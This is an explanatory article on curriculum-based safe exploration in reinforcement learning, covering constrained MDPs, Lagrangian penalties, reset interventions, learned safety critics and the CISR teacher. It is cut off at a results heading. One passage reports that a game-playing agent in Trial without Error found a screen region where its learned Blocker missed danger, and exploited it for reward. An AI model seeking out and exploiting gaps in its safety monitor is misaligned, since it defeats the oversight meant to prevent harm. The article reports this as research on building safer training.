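# Curriculum induction for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

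## Learning a task without entering unsafe states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. On a physical machine, some of these errors are expensive. Curriculum induction for safe exploration is a group of training schemes that try to prevent dangerous errors while the program still learns by trial and error. A teacher, which may be a program or a person, sets the conditions under which the learner, or student, trains. It can pull the student back from danger, give it easier tasks, or change how much risk it may take. The teacher changes these safeguards as the student improves, and the resulting sequence is the curriculum. The teacher withdraws at the end, and the main open question is whether the student stays safe afterward.

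A wheeled robot must cross a room to a charging point, and there is an open stairwell beside the shortest route. At each moment the robot is in some state, here its position and speed. It takes an action, such as turning its wheels, and ends up in a new state that depends partly on chance, because the wheels slip. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The designer assigns rewards, perhaps ten points for arriving and a small deduction for every second on the way. An episode runs from the starting position until the robot arrives, falls or runs out of time, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected return. At first the robot has no information about what its actions lead to, so it has to explore by trying actions whose outcomes it cannot predict. When it does this beside the stairwell, it sometimes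 falls.

A program may fail hundreds of times while learning a task. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle with no guidance except a penalty for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, trained students to land a simulated spacecraft, and those without a teacher failed about 1,229 times each during training. In a simulator, these failures use up only computing time. On real robots, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, every attempt uses up equipment and often human labour, and a failure may damage something or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue.

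### A limit on expected cost

The standard way to write down "reach the goal, but don't fall" is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, where those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost $c$, which the designer attaches to whatever is dangerous, and a cost limit $\kappa$:

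$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \kappa,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ over an episode and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected cost. Turchetta and colleagues set the cost to 1 for entering an unsafe state, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability that an episode ends in the stairwell, and $\kappa = 0.01$ permits one fall in a hundred episodes. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the general definition, which allows several costs, each with its own limit, and discounts later costs.

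The constraint applies to an average, so unless the limit is zero, a policy that meets it can still send the robot down the stairs in any given episode. But if the wheels can slip anywhere, there may be no policy that both reaches the goal and meets a limit of zero, and Gu and colleagues warn that limits this strict can severely reduce the reward.

### Putting a price on violations

One could replace the constraint with a fixed penalty for each fall, but someone then has to guess the size of the penalty. A 1985 experiment shows the difficulty. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto had a program balance a pole on a simulated cart, then added a small penalty whenever the pole was within one degree of vertical. The share of time the pole spent in that region fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced it further but made crashing the cart into the end of its track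 relatively more attractive, and the program failed to balance the pole more often.

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. It introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as the price of a unit of cost, and scores policies by

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \kappa\big).$$

Training alternates between two updates. With the price fixed, the student improves its policy on this score by ordinary reinforcement learning. Then the price moves according to how far the new policy's cost lies from the limit:

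$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - \kappa)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the student exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. Researchers call such methods primal-dual, the policy being the primal variable and the price the dual one.

Suppose the robot has two routes. The short one, along the stairwell, has an expected return of 10 and a fall in 20% of episodes. The detour has a return of 6 and no falls. The cost limit is 0.05, and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero. The short route scores higher until $\lambda$ reaches 20, where $10 - 0.2\lambda$ equals 6. With $\eta = 10$, each update on the short route adds 1.5 to $\lambda$. If the student always takes the higher-scoring route, and the detour when they tie, its first 14 policies all break the limit. By then $\lambda$ is 21 and the student switches to the detour, where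 each update lowers $\lambda$ by 0.5 because the cost is below the limit. After three policies on the detour, $\lambda$ is 19.5 and the student returns to the short route. It repeats this cycle forever, with one policy on the short route and three on the detour. Its average cost over a cycle is exactly 0.05, but every fourth policy has a cost of four times the limit.

Real students change their policies more gradually than this, but the oscillation is a known property of the method. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) explains that the theory guarantees convergence only for a mixture, a policy drawn at random from all those the student has held during training. The last policy may not converge. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the oscillation to the multiplier's lag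 behind the policy, which makes it penalise too little at first and then too much, so training swings between violations and excessive caution.

One approach to damping these swings borrows the PID controller from engineering, which responds to the current error and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated error that the plain method tracks. *CSPO* (2026) names the extra settings to tune as a drawback. When *LOCU* (2026) tried a range of those settings on a task with several constraints, only a narrow band kept the cost reasonably steady near its limits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID controller with one that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation in simulation. Better control of the multiplier shortens the violations but can't prevent the early ones, because the multiplier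 responds to measured cost, which with this cost function is zero until the robot falls.

### Safety during training and after it

A student can therefore finish with a safe policy after a long series of unsafe ones. Turchetta and colleagues criticize earlier CMDP solvers for this. Given enough experience, these solvers find a nearly optimal and nearly safe policy, but they violate the constraints while gathering that experience. Training failures are the unsafe states that the student reaches while it learns. The deployment failure rate is the share of episodes that end in an unsafe state after training, with no teacher present. Neither number determines the other. The spacecraft students that failed about 1,229 times in training still had a deployment failure rate of 7.9%.

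For costs that come in degrees, a third measure adds up the excess. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call it constraint violation regret, the cost above the limit accumulated over training. For a student that holds policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ in episodes 1 to $K$, it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - \kappa\big).$$

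Without the "max", a very cautious episode would cancel a dangerous one. If the robot on its two routes changes policy after each episode, the plain sum over a cycle is $0.15 - 3 \times 0.05 = 0$, which looks like perfect compliance, but the regret with the "max" grows by 0.15 every cycle. Müller and colleagues call the plain sum weak regret and the version with the "max" strong regret. They argue that only strong regret describes safety while learning, since driving too carefully in one episode does not undo a crash in the episode before.

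Their own algorithm adds a regularising term that damps the oscillation. It was the first efficient primal-dual method proven to have strong regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, though the proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improved the rate to the square root of the number of episodes, so training a hundred times as long raises the bound about tenfold. Under both guarantees, the average excess violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but the total may keep growing. They are therefore more useful for a robot whose violations cause scratches than for one that can fall down a stairwell.

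### Why the first step cannot be safe without help

Suppose a robot starts in a dark room with a stairwell on either its left or its right. Before it moves, its observations are the same in both cases, so its policy must be the same too. Turning either way risks a fall in one of the two cases. Standing still is safe, but the robot then learns nothing about either side and never reaches the goal. No learning rule can solve this, because the robot lacks the information that a fall would give it. Turchetta and colleagues call learning safely in an unknown environment a "seemingly impossible problem".

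Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that a student can avoid violations entirely, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, if it already has a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose cost is below the limit by some margin. Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates of unseen rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs. If a strictly safe policy exists but the student does not know it, the algorithm guarantees only that total violation stays bounded. Even the stronger guarantee covers only expected cost, so the student may still sometimes enter unsafe states if the limit is above zero.

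Other approaches give the student different knowledge in advance. Some supply a fairly accurate model of how the robot moves, so the student can predict the result of an action before taking it. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) mentions a variant that needs only an abstraction of such a model and achieves zero violations, but has no guarantee on reward. Another family assumes smooth dynamics, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results, and gradually expands the region considered safe. A third relies on demonstrations from someone who can already do the task. Turchetta and colleagues object that these assumptions often fail where safety matters most. In driving, a slight change of steering can make the difference between passing safely and crashing. The edge of a stairwell also breaks the smoothness assumption.

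A teacher moves prior knowledge out of the student and reduces how much of it anyone must have. According to Turchetta and colleagues, their teacher needs neither a policy for the task nor the student's reward function, but whoever designs the resets may still need a rough, local idea of the dynamics. For the robot, this means knowing where the stairwell is and how far the robot can roll before somebody stops it. This knowledge has to be right, but it is much less than knowing how to cross the room.

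### What a teacher can change

The teacher can protect the student in three ways. The most direct is to move the robot somewhere safe when it gets too close to the edge, as Turchetta and colleagues do. The second is to choose the training tasks, for instance by placing the charging point far from the stairwell at first and moving it closer later. Easier tasks are not necessarily safer, however. Koprulu and colleagues argue that existing methods for generating curricula ignore safety constraints and may select tasks that lead the student to violate them. The third is to change the cost limit during training. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, for example, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) gradually tighten the constraints until they match those of deployment.

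Only the reset physically stops a fall. Choosing tasks makes falls less likely, and a cost limit affects what the student learns from them. A loose limit early in training may allow more falls than the final limit would, in exchange for faster learning.

The idea of training on an altered version of the problem is much older than its use for safety. Selfridge and colleagues suggested that a program might first learn to control a simpler physical system, then keep learning while the trainer gradually changes that system into the real one. Their pole-balancing program failed more than 250 times before reaching the required standard when it started on a two-metre track. When it started on a 4.8-metre track that they shortened in stages, it failed 82 times in all. But the saving depended on the kind of change. A program that learned with a light pole and then a heavy one failed 88 times (68 and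 then 20), about the same as the 86 failures of one that started with the heavy pole.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, then altered the physics of the task itself. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *shaping the reward landscape without shaping the reward* credits Randløv with the first formal account of training wheels as a temporary change to a system's dynamics. According to *Shaping in Practice* (Heim, Ruppert and colleagues, 2017), the altered environment in Randløv's simulation gradually converged to the original. Heim and colleagues applied the idea to hardware by making temporary mechanical changes to a robot leg that was learning to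 hop fast. All this work aimed to make learning easier, and falls mattered mainly as a measure of how long learning took.

Turchetta and colleagues applied the same idea to safety. In their example, a child learning to cycle gets training wheels, then an adult running behind, then elbow and knee pads, and moves on from each when the riding looks good enough. They describe their method as the first, to their knowledge, to use curriculum learning for ensuring safety. In their setting, any one of the teacher's safeguards would protect the student if it stayed in place throughout training. They use a sequence because a safeguard kept too long begins to hold the student back, as training wheels do.

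## Designing the resets that keep the learner safe

A teacher that moves the student away from danger needs a rule for when to step in and a rule for where to put the student. Turchetta and colleagues call this pair an intervention and write it as $\langle \mathcal{D}_i, \mathcal{T}_i \rangle$. The set $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains the trigger states, and $\mathcal{T}_i(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that a student in trigger state $s$ resumes from state $s'$, which always lies outside $\mathcal{D}_i$. For the robot crossing the room, the trigger states might be all positions within a metre of the stairwell, and the reset might return the robot to where it was a second earlier.

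An intervention changes how the student's environment responds to its actions. If $\mathcal{P}$ gives the ordinary transition probabilities, the student now trains under

$$\mathcal{P}_i(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } s \notin \mathcal{D}_i, \\ \mathcal{T}_i(s' \mid s) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{D}_i. \end{cases}$$

In a trigger state, the student's action has no effect and the reward for that step is zero, while all other states are unchanged. A rescue therefore carries no direct penalty, so Turchetta and colleagues add a second constraint: the expected number of trigger states the student enters per episode must stay within a tolerance $\tau_i$. Their students use the Lagrangian method, which turns this tolerance into a penalty for each rescue. The student does not know the trigger states in advance and has to learn from experience which actions lead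 to them.

### When the resets guarantee safety

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of unsafe states. Turchetta and colleagues prove that training is safe under two conditions. The trigger set must contain every unsafe state, and no action taken outside the trigger set may lead to an unsafe state in a single step:

$$\mathcal{D} \subseteq \mathcal{D}_i, \qquad \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s,a) = 0 \;\text{ for all } s \notin \mathcal{D}_i,\; s' \in \mathcal{D} \text{ and all } a.$$

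The proof has two cases for each step the student takes. If the student is outside the trigger set, the ordinary dynamics apply, and the second condition rules out an unsafe next state. If the student is in a trigger state that is not itself unsafe, the teacher picks a next state outside $\mathcal{D}_i$, and therefore outside $\mathcal{D}$. The next state is safe in both cases, so a student that starts in a safe state remains in safe states as long as the teacher is present.

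Turchetta and colleagues state the result for an "optimal student", but the proof doesn't use the student's policy, so the guarantee also covers a student that acts at random or even heads for the stairwell on purpose. A teacher gets around the problem of the dark room because the trigger set already contains the location of the stairs, which the student still doesn't know.

However, the zero in the second condition is hard to achieve. Suppose a robot beside the trigger zone has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of skidding right across it. Over an episode of 500 such steps, its chance of falling is about 5%. If the wheels can slip any distance, however rarely, no zone of limited width meets the condition exactly, and the designer can only make a fall unlikely.

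### How wide the buffer must be

On a grid where each move covers one cell, a single ring of trigger cells around the danger is enough, because even a slip that sends the student sideways moves it only one cell. If a move could cover three cells, the ring would have to be three cells thick.

A physical robot can't stop within one step, so its buffer depends on its speed. If the robot moves towards the edge at speed $v$, the brakes take effect after a delay $t_d$ and they slow it at a rate $b$, it needs a distance of

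$$d(v) = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 s and braking of 4 m/s², the robot travels 0.2 m during the delay and 0.5 m while braking, so its stopping distance $d(v)$ is 0.7 m. At 1 m/s, it is only about 0.23 m. The trigger set is therefore better defined by combinations of position and speed, with the teacher stepping in when the distance to the edge falls to $d(v)$. A trigger zone based on position alone would have to be 0.7 m wide everywhere, which would stop a slow robot from using a passage half a metre from the stairwell, even though it could brake in time.

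The designer also has to allow for the teacher's limits. If the teacher checks the robot's position only every 0.1 s, the robot may travel another 0.2 m between checks, so the buffer grows to 0.9 m. Overestimating the robot's deceleration is dangerous. On a wet floor that allows only 3 m/s², a robot that starts its emergency stop 0.7 m from the edge goes over it at 1 m/s. The designer doesn't need the exact figure, however, because assuming 2.5 m/s² gives a buffer of 1 m, which is enough for both wet and dry floors.

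### The resets in Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander

Turchetta and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks. In *Frozen Lake*, the student crosses a map of 10 by 10 cells to reach a goal without entering a lake. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 80% and to each side with probability 10%. The student gets 6 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for any other step.

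This map has three interventions. Two are soft resets, which put the student back where it was one step before the rescue. One triggers when the student is one cell from a lake and the other when it is two cells away, and both have a tolerance of 0.1, or one rescue in ten episodes on average. The third is a hard reset, which triggers one cell from a lake, sends the student back to the start and has a tolerance of zero.

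Where the student resumes after a reset strongly affects what it can discover. Suppose the path to the goal passes ten places where an untrained student has an even chance of straying into a trigger cell. Under soft resets, each mistake wastes one move, so the student needs 20 moves on average to get through. Under hard resets, it needs ten good moves in a row, which takes about 2,000 moves on average. In the experiment, students that trained only under the hard reset never learned to reach the goal.

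The hard reset is closer than the soft reset to the real consequences of a mistake. In the original task, entering a lake ends the episode and the student loses all its progress. With a soft reset, it loses a step and incurs whatever penalty the tolerance sets for rescues. Neither type of reset lets the student practise getting out of trouble by itself, because the student's actions have no effect in the trigger cells.

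*Lunar Lander* needs triggers that depend on speed. The student has to land a spacecraft on rugged ground whose shape changes in every episode, and it observes its position, speed and tilt but not its height above the ground. Only the landing pad stays the same. It is flat, lies at height 0 and stretches from −0.2 to 0.2 on a map that runs from −1 to 1. Above the pad, the teacher steps in when the vertical speed exceeds $0.3 + 10y$ or the tilt exceeds $0.5 + 10y$, where $y$ is the height, so the limits tighten as the craft descends. To either side of the pad, it steps in when the craft drops below a sloping line,

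$$y \le a\,(|x| - 0.2).$$

The two lines form a funnel with the pad at the bottom. The narrow funnel has a slope of $a = 20$, so at height 1 the craft can be only 0.05 beyond either edge of the pad. The wide funnel has a slope of 0.5 and spans the whole map at height 0.4. After either trigger, the teacher stops the craft and sets it upright. If the craft was to one side of the pad, the teacher also moves it diagonally upwards and inwards, to a second line inside the funnel.

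The narrow funnel helps exploration by keeping a beginner above the only place where it can land. It also closes off most of the map, and for that reason one NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper did not understand why it should help. The wide funnel is closer to the original task but harder to learn in. Under both funnels, a beginner may be rescued repeatedly without ever landing or crashing, so Turchetta and colleagues had to end training episodes after 500 steps, with a penalty of 100 points.

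The funnels don't fully meet the two conditions for safe training. Students still failed about once each in training with the narrow funnel and 3.4 times with the wide one, though this is far below the 1,229 failures without a teacher. One possible reason for the difference is that the trigger doesn't depend on speed outside the pad, and the wide funnel's line starts very low, only 0.05 above the level of the pad at $x = 0.3$. A craft that falls fast there, or meets a rise in the ground, may crash before the teacher can act.

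### What the designer has to know

The guarantee depends on the designer choosing a suitable trigger set. Another reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper asked how a designer could surround the unsafe states without knowing the dynamics, and thought such resets would require detailed knowledge of the task. A third complained that the paper assumes safe interventions without discussing whether they are feasible.

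In the published paper, Turchetta and colleagues rely on the designer's rough, local knowledge of the dynamics. They add that simple controllers already provide this kind of protection. Some keep drones from stalling, and stall prevention and collision avoidance systems on aircraft come close to absolute safety.

The braking example supports them up to a point, since cautious estimates of the delay and the braking are enough there. But someone must be able to say where the danger is. In *Lunar Lander*, nobody knew the shape of the ground in advance, so the designers could protect the student only by keeping it above the one surface they did know. The reviewer who had asked about the dynamics wrote that the response from Turchetta and colleagues addressed most of the concerns, and all the reviewers supported acceptance in the end.

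The same reviewer pointed out that many resets teleport the student. A simulator can place a spacecraft anywhere, but someone has to physically move a real robot. Turchetta and colleagues require resets to be physically possible, though the teacher may use means that the student lacks. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes a hardware teacher of this kind, a robot arm that holds a humanoid robot upright while it learns to walk on a treadmill. When the humanoid's torso tilts too far, or a sensor registers a strong sideways pull, the arm lifts the humanoid and training starts again. The arm also lowers by 2 cm over 50,000 steps, until it carries almost none of the humanoid's weight.

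### Learning when to step in

If the designer can't specify where danger begins, the teacher can learn it from data. The data must contain failures, or at least actions that would have led to failure, and the methods differ in how they obtain these examples.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) treat an action as dangerous if the robot may be unable to undo it. They train a forward policy that attempts the task together with a reset policy that brings the robot back to its starting position. Before the robot carries out an action chosen by the forward policy, the program estimates the return the reset policy could still achieve afterwards. If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability of getting back. When the estimate is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. If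 the reset policy then fails several times to reach the start, a person has to reset the robot. The method counts these manual resets as failures and aims to reduce them.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. On a simulated task of pushing a puck to a target, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half the manual resets, and for a simulated animal running along a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many as ordinary training. Ordinary training in these two comparisons includes a manual reset after every episode, so part of the reduction comes from automating routine returns to the start. Eysenbach and colleagues showed the effect of caution more clearly by varying only the threshold. On the puck task, a higher threshold reduced manual resets by a third with almost no loss of reward.

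This safeguard relaxes automatically as the reset policy improves, because the robot can return from more places. Eysenbach and colleagues used this to teach a robot to insert a peg into a hole. They made insertion the reset policy's task and started with the peg in the hole. At first the program intervened after the forward policy had pulled the peg out a little way, and later it let the policy pull the peg further. The robot learned to insert the peg, while one that practised only insertion, starting from outside the hole, did not.

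The method is weakest early in training, because its estimates are unreliable for places the robot has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train 20 estimators and cancel an action if any one of them gives a value below the threshold. With a single estimator, the robot failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets. The researchers acknowledge that the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. This may be acceptable when a puck slides off a table, but the robot by the stairwell would have to fall down the stairs before it learned to avoid them.

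A human overseer can provide the same knowledge without any failures. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every frame for the first 4.5 hours while a student learned an Atari video game. When the student chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the student received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the supervision. They set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even though it would then block some actions needlessly.

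Two of the games had simple catastrophes. In *Pong*, for instance, the student must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Students without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while students overseen by a person and then by the Blocker caused none in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

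In *Road Runner*, a player who dies at the right moment can repeat an easy level and score more points. An earlier Blocker for the game failed after 16 million frames, when the student found a corner at the top of the screen where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the network, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A trigger set that meets Turchetta and colleagues' two conditions protects any student, but a learned trigger may have gaps, and a student that gains reward from the danger tends to find them.

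The price of this method is human time, which Saunders and colleagues calculate as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophe examples that the Blocker needs. For *Pong* the figures were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or a little over four hours. The ratio $\rho$ was this low only because a beginner tries catastrophic actions so often. After the student had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

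Saunders and colleagues also tried a comparison run in which a person blocked the student's catastrophic actions at first, and afterwards the student received only penalties. The student kept causing catastrophes in *Pong* at a low rate that did not fall to zero. The cause appears to be forgetting. In one student that had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten as learning continued. Students under the Blocker still attempted about one catastrophe per hundred episodes, and the attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and the randomness in the student's choices. Their scheme therefore keeps the Blocker on permanently.

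Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, collect the failures before training begins. For most of their tasks, they repeatedly steer the robot into the nearest obstacle and record what happens. From these recordings they train a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to end in a violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

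Here $c_t$ is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later violations. When the estimate for the student's proposed action exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, a separate recovery policy acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy continue to learn during training.

The two settings determine the buffer's width in steps. A collision that is certain to happen $k$ steps from now has a risk value of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}$. On a physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues set $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ to 0.55 and the threshold to 0.05. Since $0.55^5$ is just above 0.05 and $0.55^6$ is about 0.03, a correct critic would trigger a rescue five steps before a certain collision but not six. Raising $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives earlier warnings, but if it is too high, the critic can no longer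 distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

In six simulated tasks, the method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and it was three times as high on a physical robot, a surgical arm that had to steer around obstacles using camera images. These ratios cover only what happened after training began. Of the 6,000 steps recorded in advance on the physical robot, 649 contained a violation. The competing methods that use a safety critic had the same recordings, so the comparison with them is fair, but the robot still had to hit obstacles to produce the data. For a simulated task of pulling out one block without toppling the others, Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied 20,000 steps with 363 violations, but 1,000 steps also worked well, and at the same rate these would contain about 18 violations.

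Newer work tries to automate more of the human overseer's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent on a real robot at the same time as the student. The agent decides when to take over, which correction to make and when to hand control back. A person can still take control to protect against the agent's mistakes while it is learning.

### When the rescue itself fails

Turchetta and colleagues assume in their proof that every reset succeeds. A recovery policy can fail, because it has to bring a moving robot back to safety under ordinary physics. Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control. In the task with the blocks, it was 95% to 98%. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but the rescue failed or began too late, so a better recovery policy would help. On the physical robot, a surgical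 arm, the share was zero. The critic had missed the danger before every collision, so the arm needed a better trigger for the recovery policy.

*SEVI* (2026) trains the recovery policy on 200 recordings of successful corrections, in which a person remotely operates the robot close to the point of failure and steers it back. Part of the training objective keeps the policy's actions close to the demonstrated ones, because a policy trained on so little data could otherwise choose untested actions.

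If a reliable recovery controller already exists, the designer can use it unchanged. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe region around a robot's upright standing posture, and a fixed controller takes over whenever the robot leaves it. On three simulated walking robots, this reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with a standard algorithm. The factor of 43 is for Ant, a four-legged robot, for which 8.7% of rescues ended in a fall. Even with that failure rate, a controller can prevent most falls, but it cannot guarantee safety as a perfect reset would.

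Rescues by a second controller also complicate learning. Suppose the student proposes a left turn towards the stairwell and the controller turns right instead. If the training data record a right turn with a good outcome, the student learns nothing about its own proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action together with what actually happened, and without this change their robot rarely completed its task. Daneshmand and colleagues show that the fix doesn't carry over to algorithms that assume the current policy chose every action in the data. Their own update is

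$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{M}]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, r(\tau)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the student's policy, $\mathcal{M}$ is the safe region and $r(\tau)$ is the return of the whole episode, including the rescues. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{M}]$ is 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside it. The update thus adjusts only the student's own choices, but judges them by everything that followed.

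This update improves $J^{\text{mix}}$, the return of the student and the controller together. Daneshmand and colleagues accept this because they assume that the controller stays on after training. Turchetta and colleagues instead assume that the student must manage without interventions once training ends.

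## How the teacher learns which resets to use, and when

If every intervention keeps the student safe, the teacher can choose between them based on how they affect learning. Moving the robot back by one second and sending it back to the door may prevent the same falls, but the robot learns different things from each. In Turchetta and colleagues' method, Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement learning (CISR), the teacher learns by trial and error which interventions to use and in what order. Each trial is the complete training of one student.

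### One student after another

CISR works in rounds, and each round trains a new student from scratch:

1. The teacher settles on a curriculum policy for the round, which is its rule for choosing the next intervention from what it observes of the student.
2. The student trains under the first intervention for a fixed number of steps, 10,000 in *Frozen Lake* and 100,000 in *Lunar Lander*.
3. The teacher tests the student under the same intervention. It records the average return and the number of rescues per episode minus the tolerance.
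4. Depending on these two numbers, the curriculum policy keeps the intervention or replaces it, and the student trains for another stage.
5. After 11 stages in *Frozen Lake*, or 15 in *Lunar Lander*, the teacher measures the student's final return and adjusts the curriculum policy before the next student starts.

When the intervention changes, the student keeps its policy and its value function, which estimates the return it can expect from each state. Most of this knowledge stays valid, because an intervention only changes what happens in its trigger states. But under soft resets, a slip near a lake barely reduces the return, so the student's value estimates there will be too high after a switch to hard resets, and it has to correct them.

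Testing a half-trained student without safeguards would be dangerous, so the general method measures progress under a special intervention that meets the conditions for safe training. This intervention adds constraints to the task, so the measurement tends to underestimate how well the student could do alone. Training was over by the time Turchetta and colleagues measured the final return in their experiments, so they used the original task without safeguards.

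### The teacher's decision problem

The teacher faces a decision process of its own. The state is the student's current policy, the action is the choice of intervention, and the student's learning algorithm determines how one state leads to the next. The teacher can't observe the policy directly and has only a few statistics about it, which makes this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its reward after each stage is the student's progress. If $\hat V(\pi_n)$ is the estimated return of the student's policy after stage $n$, then

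$$R^T(0) = \hat V(\pi_0), \qquad R^T(n) = \hat V(\pi_n) - \hat V(\pi_{n-1}), \qquad \sum_{n=0}^{N} R^T(n) = \hat V(\pi_N).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so only the final policy affects the sum. Suppose one curriculum gives returns of 60, 75, 70 and 90 after successive stages, and another gives 60, 80, 85 and 85. The second is ahead until the last stage, but the first has the higher total because it ends with the higher return. A teacher that maximises this sum can therefore accept a difficult stage that temporarily lowers the student's return.

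Solving the full POMDP would be very expensive. Its states are all the policies that a student could have, and observing a single transition means training a student for thousands of steps. Turchetta and colleagues restrict the teacher to simple threshold rules. The teacher has a list of interventions and moves from the $k$-th to the next when

$$\hat V_k \ge \omega_k^{R} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat C_k \le \omega_k^{C},$$

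where $\hat V_k$ is the student's latest return under intervention $k$, $\hat C_k$ is its number of rescues above the tolerance, and the two $\omega$ values are thresholds that the teacher has to learn. A student that doesn't meet both thresholds stays where it is.

With at most $K$ switches, the teacher needs to choose $K+1$ interventions and $2K$ thresholds, for a total of $3K+1$ parameters. *Frozen Lake* allows two switches and so has seven parameters, while *Lunar Lander* allows one and has four. Since the teacher can switch only between stages, a student can follow only 30 different curricula in *Lunar Lander* and 603 in *Frozen Lake*, which has three interventions.

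The teacher searches for good parameters by Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for functions that are expensive to evaluate. Here one evaluation means training at least one student to the end. The specific algorithm is GP-UCB. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results so far, on the assumption that similar parameters lead to similar final returns. For any untried parameters $x$, the model gives a predicted return $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for the uncertainty of the prediction. The next curriculum policy to try is the one that maximises

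$$\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher would prefer a policy with a predicted return of 190 and a standard deviation of 30 to one with a prediction of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. The first may turn out worse, but the teacher learns more from trying it.

### Results in Frozen Lake

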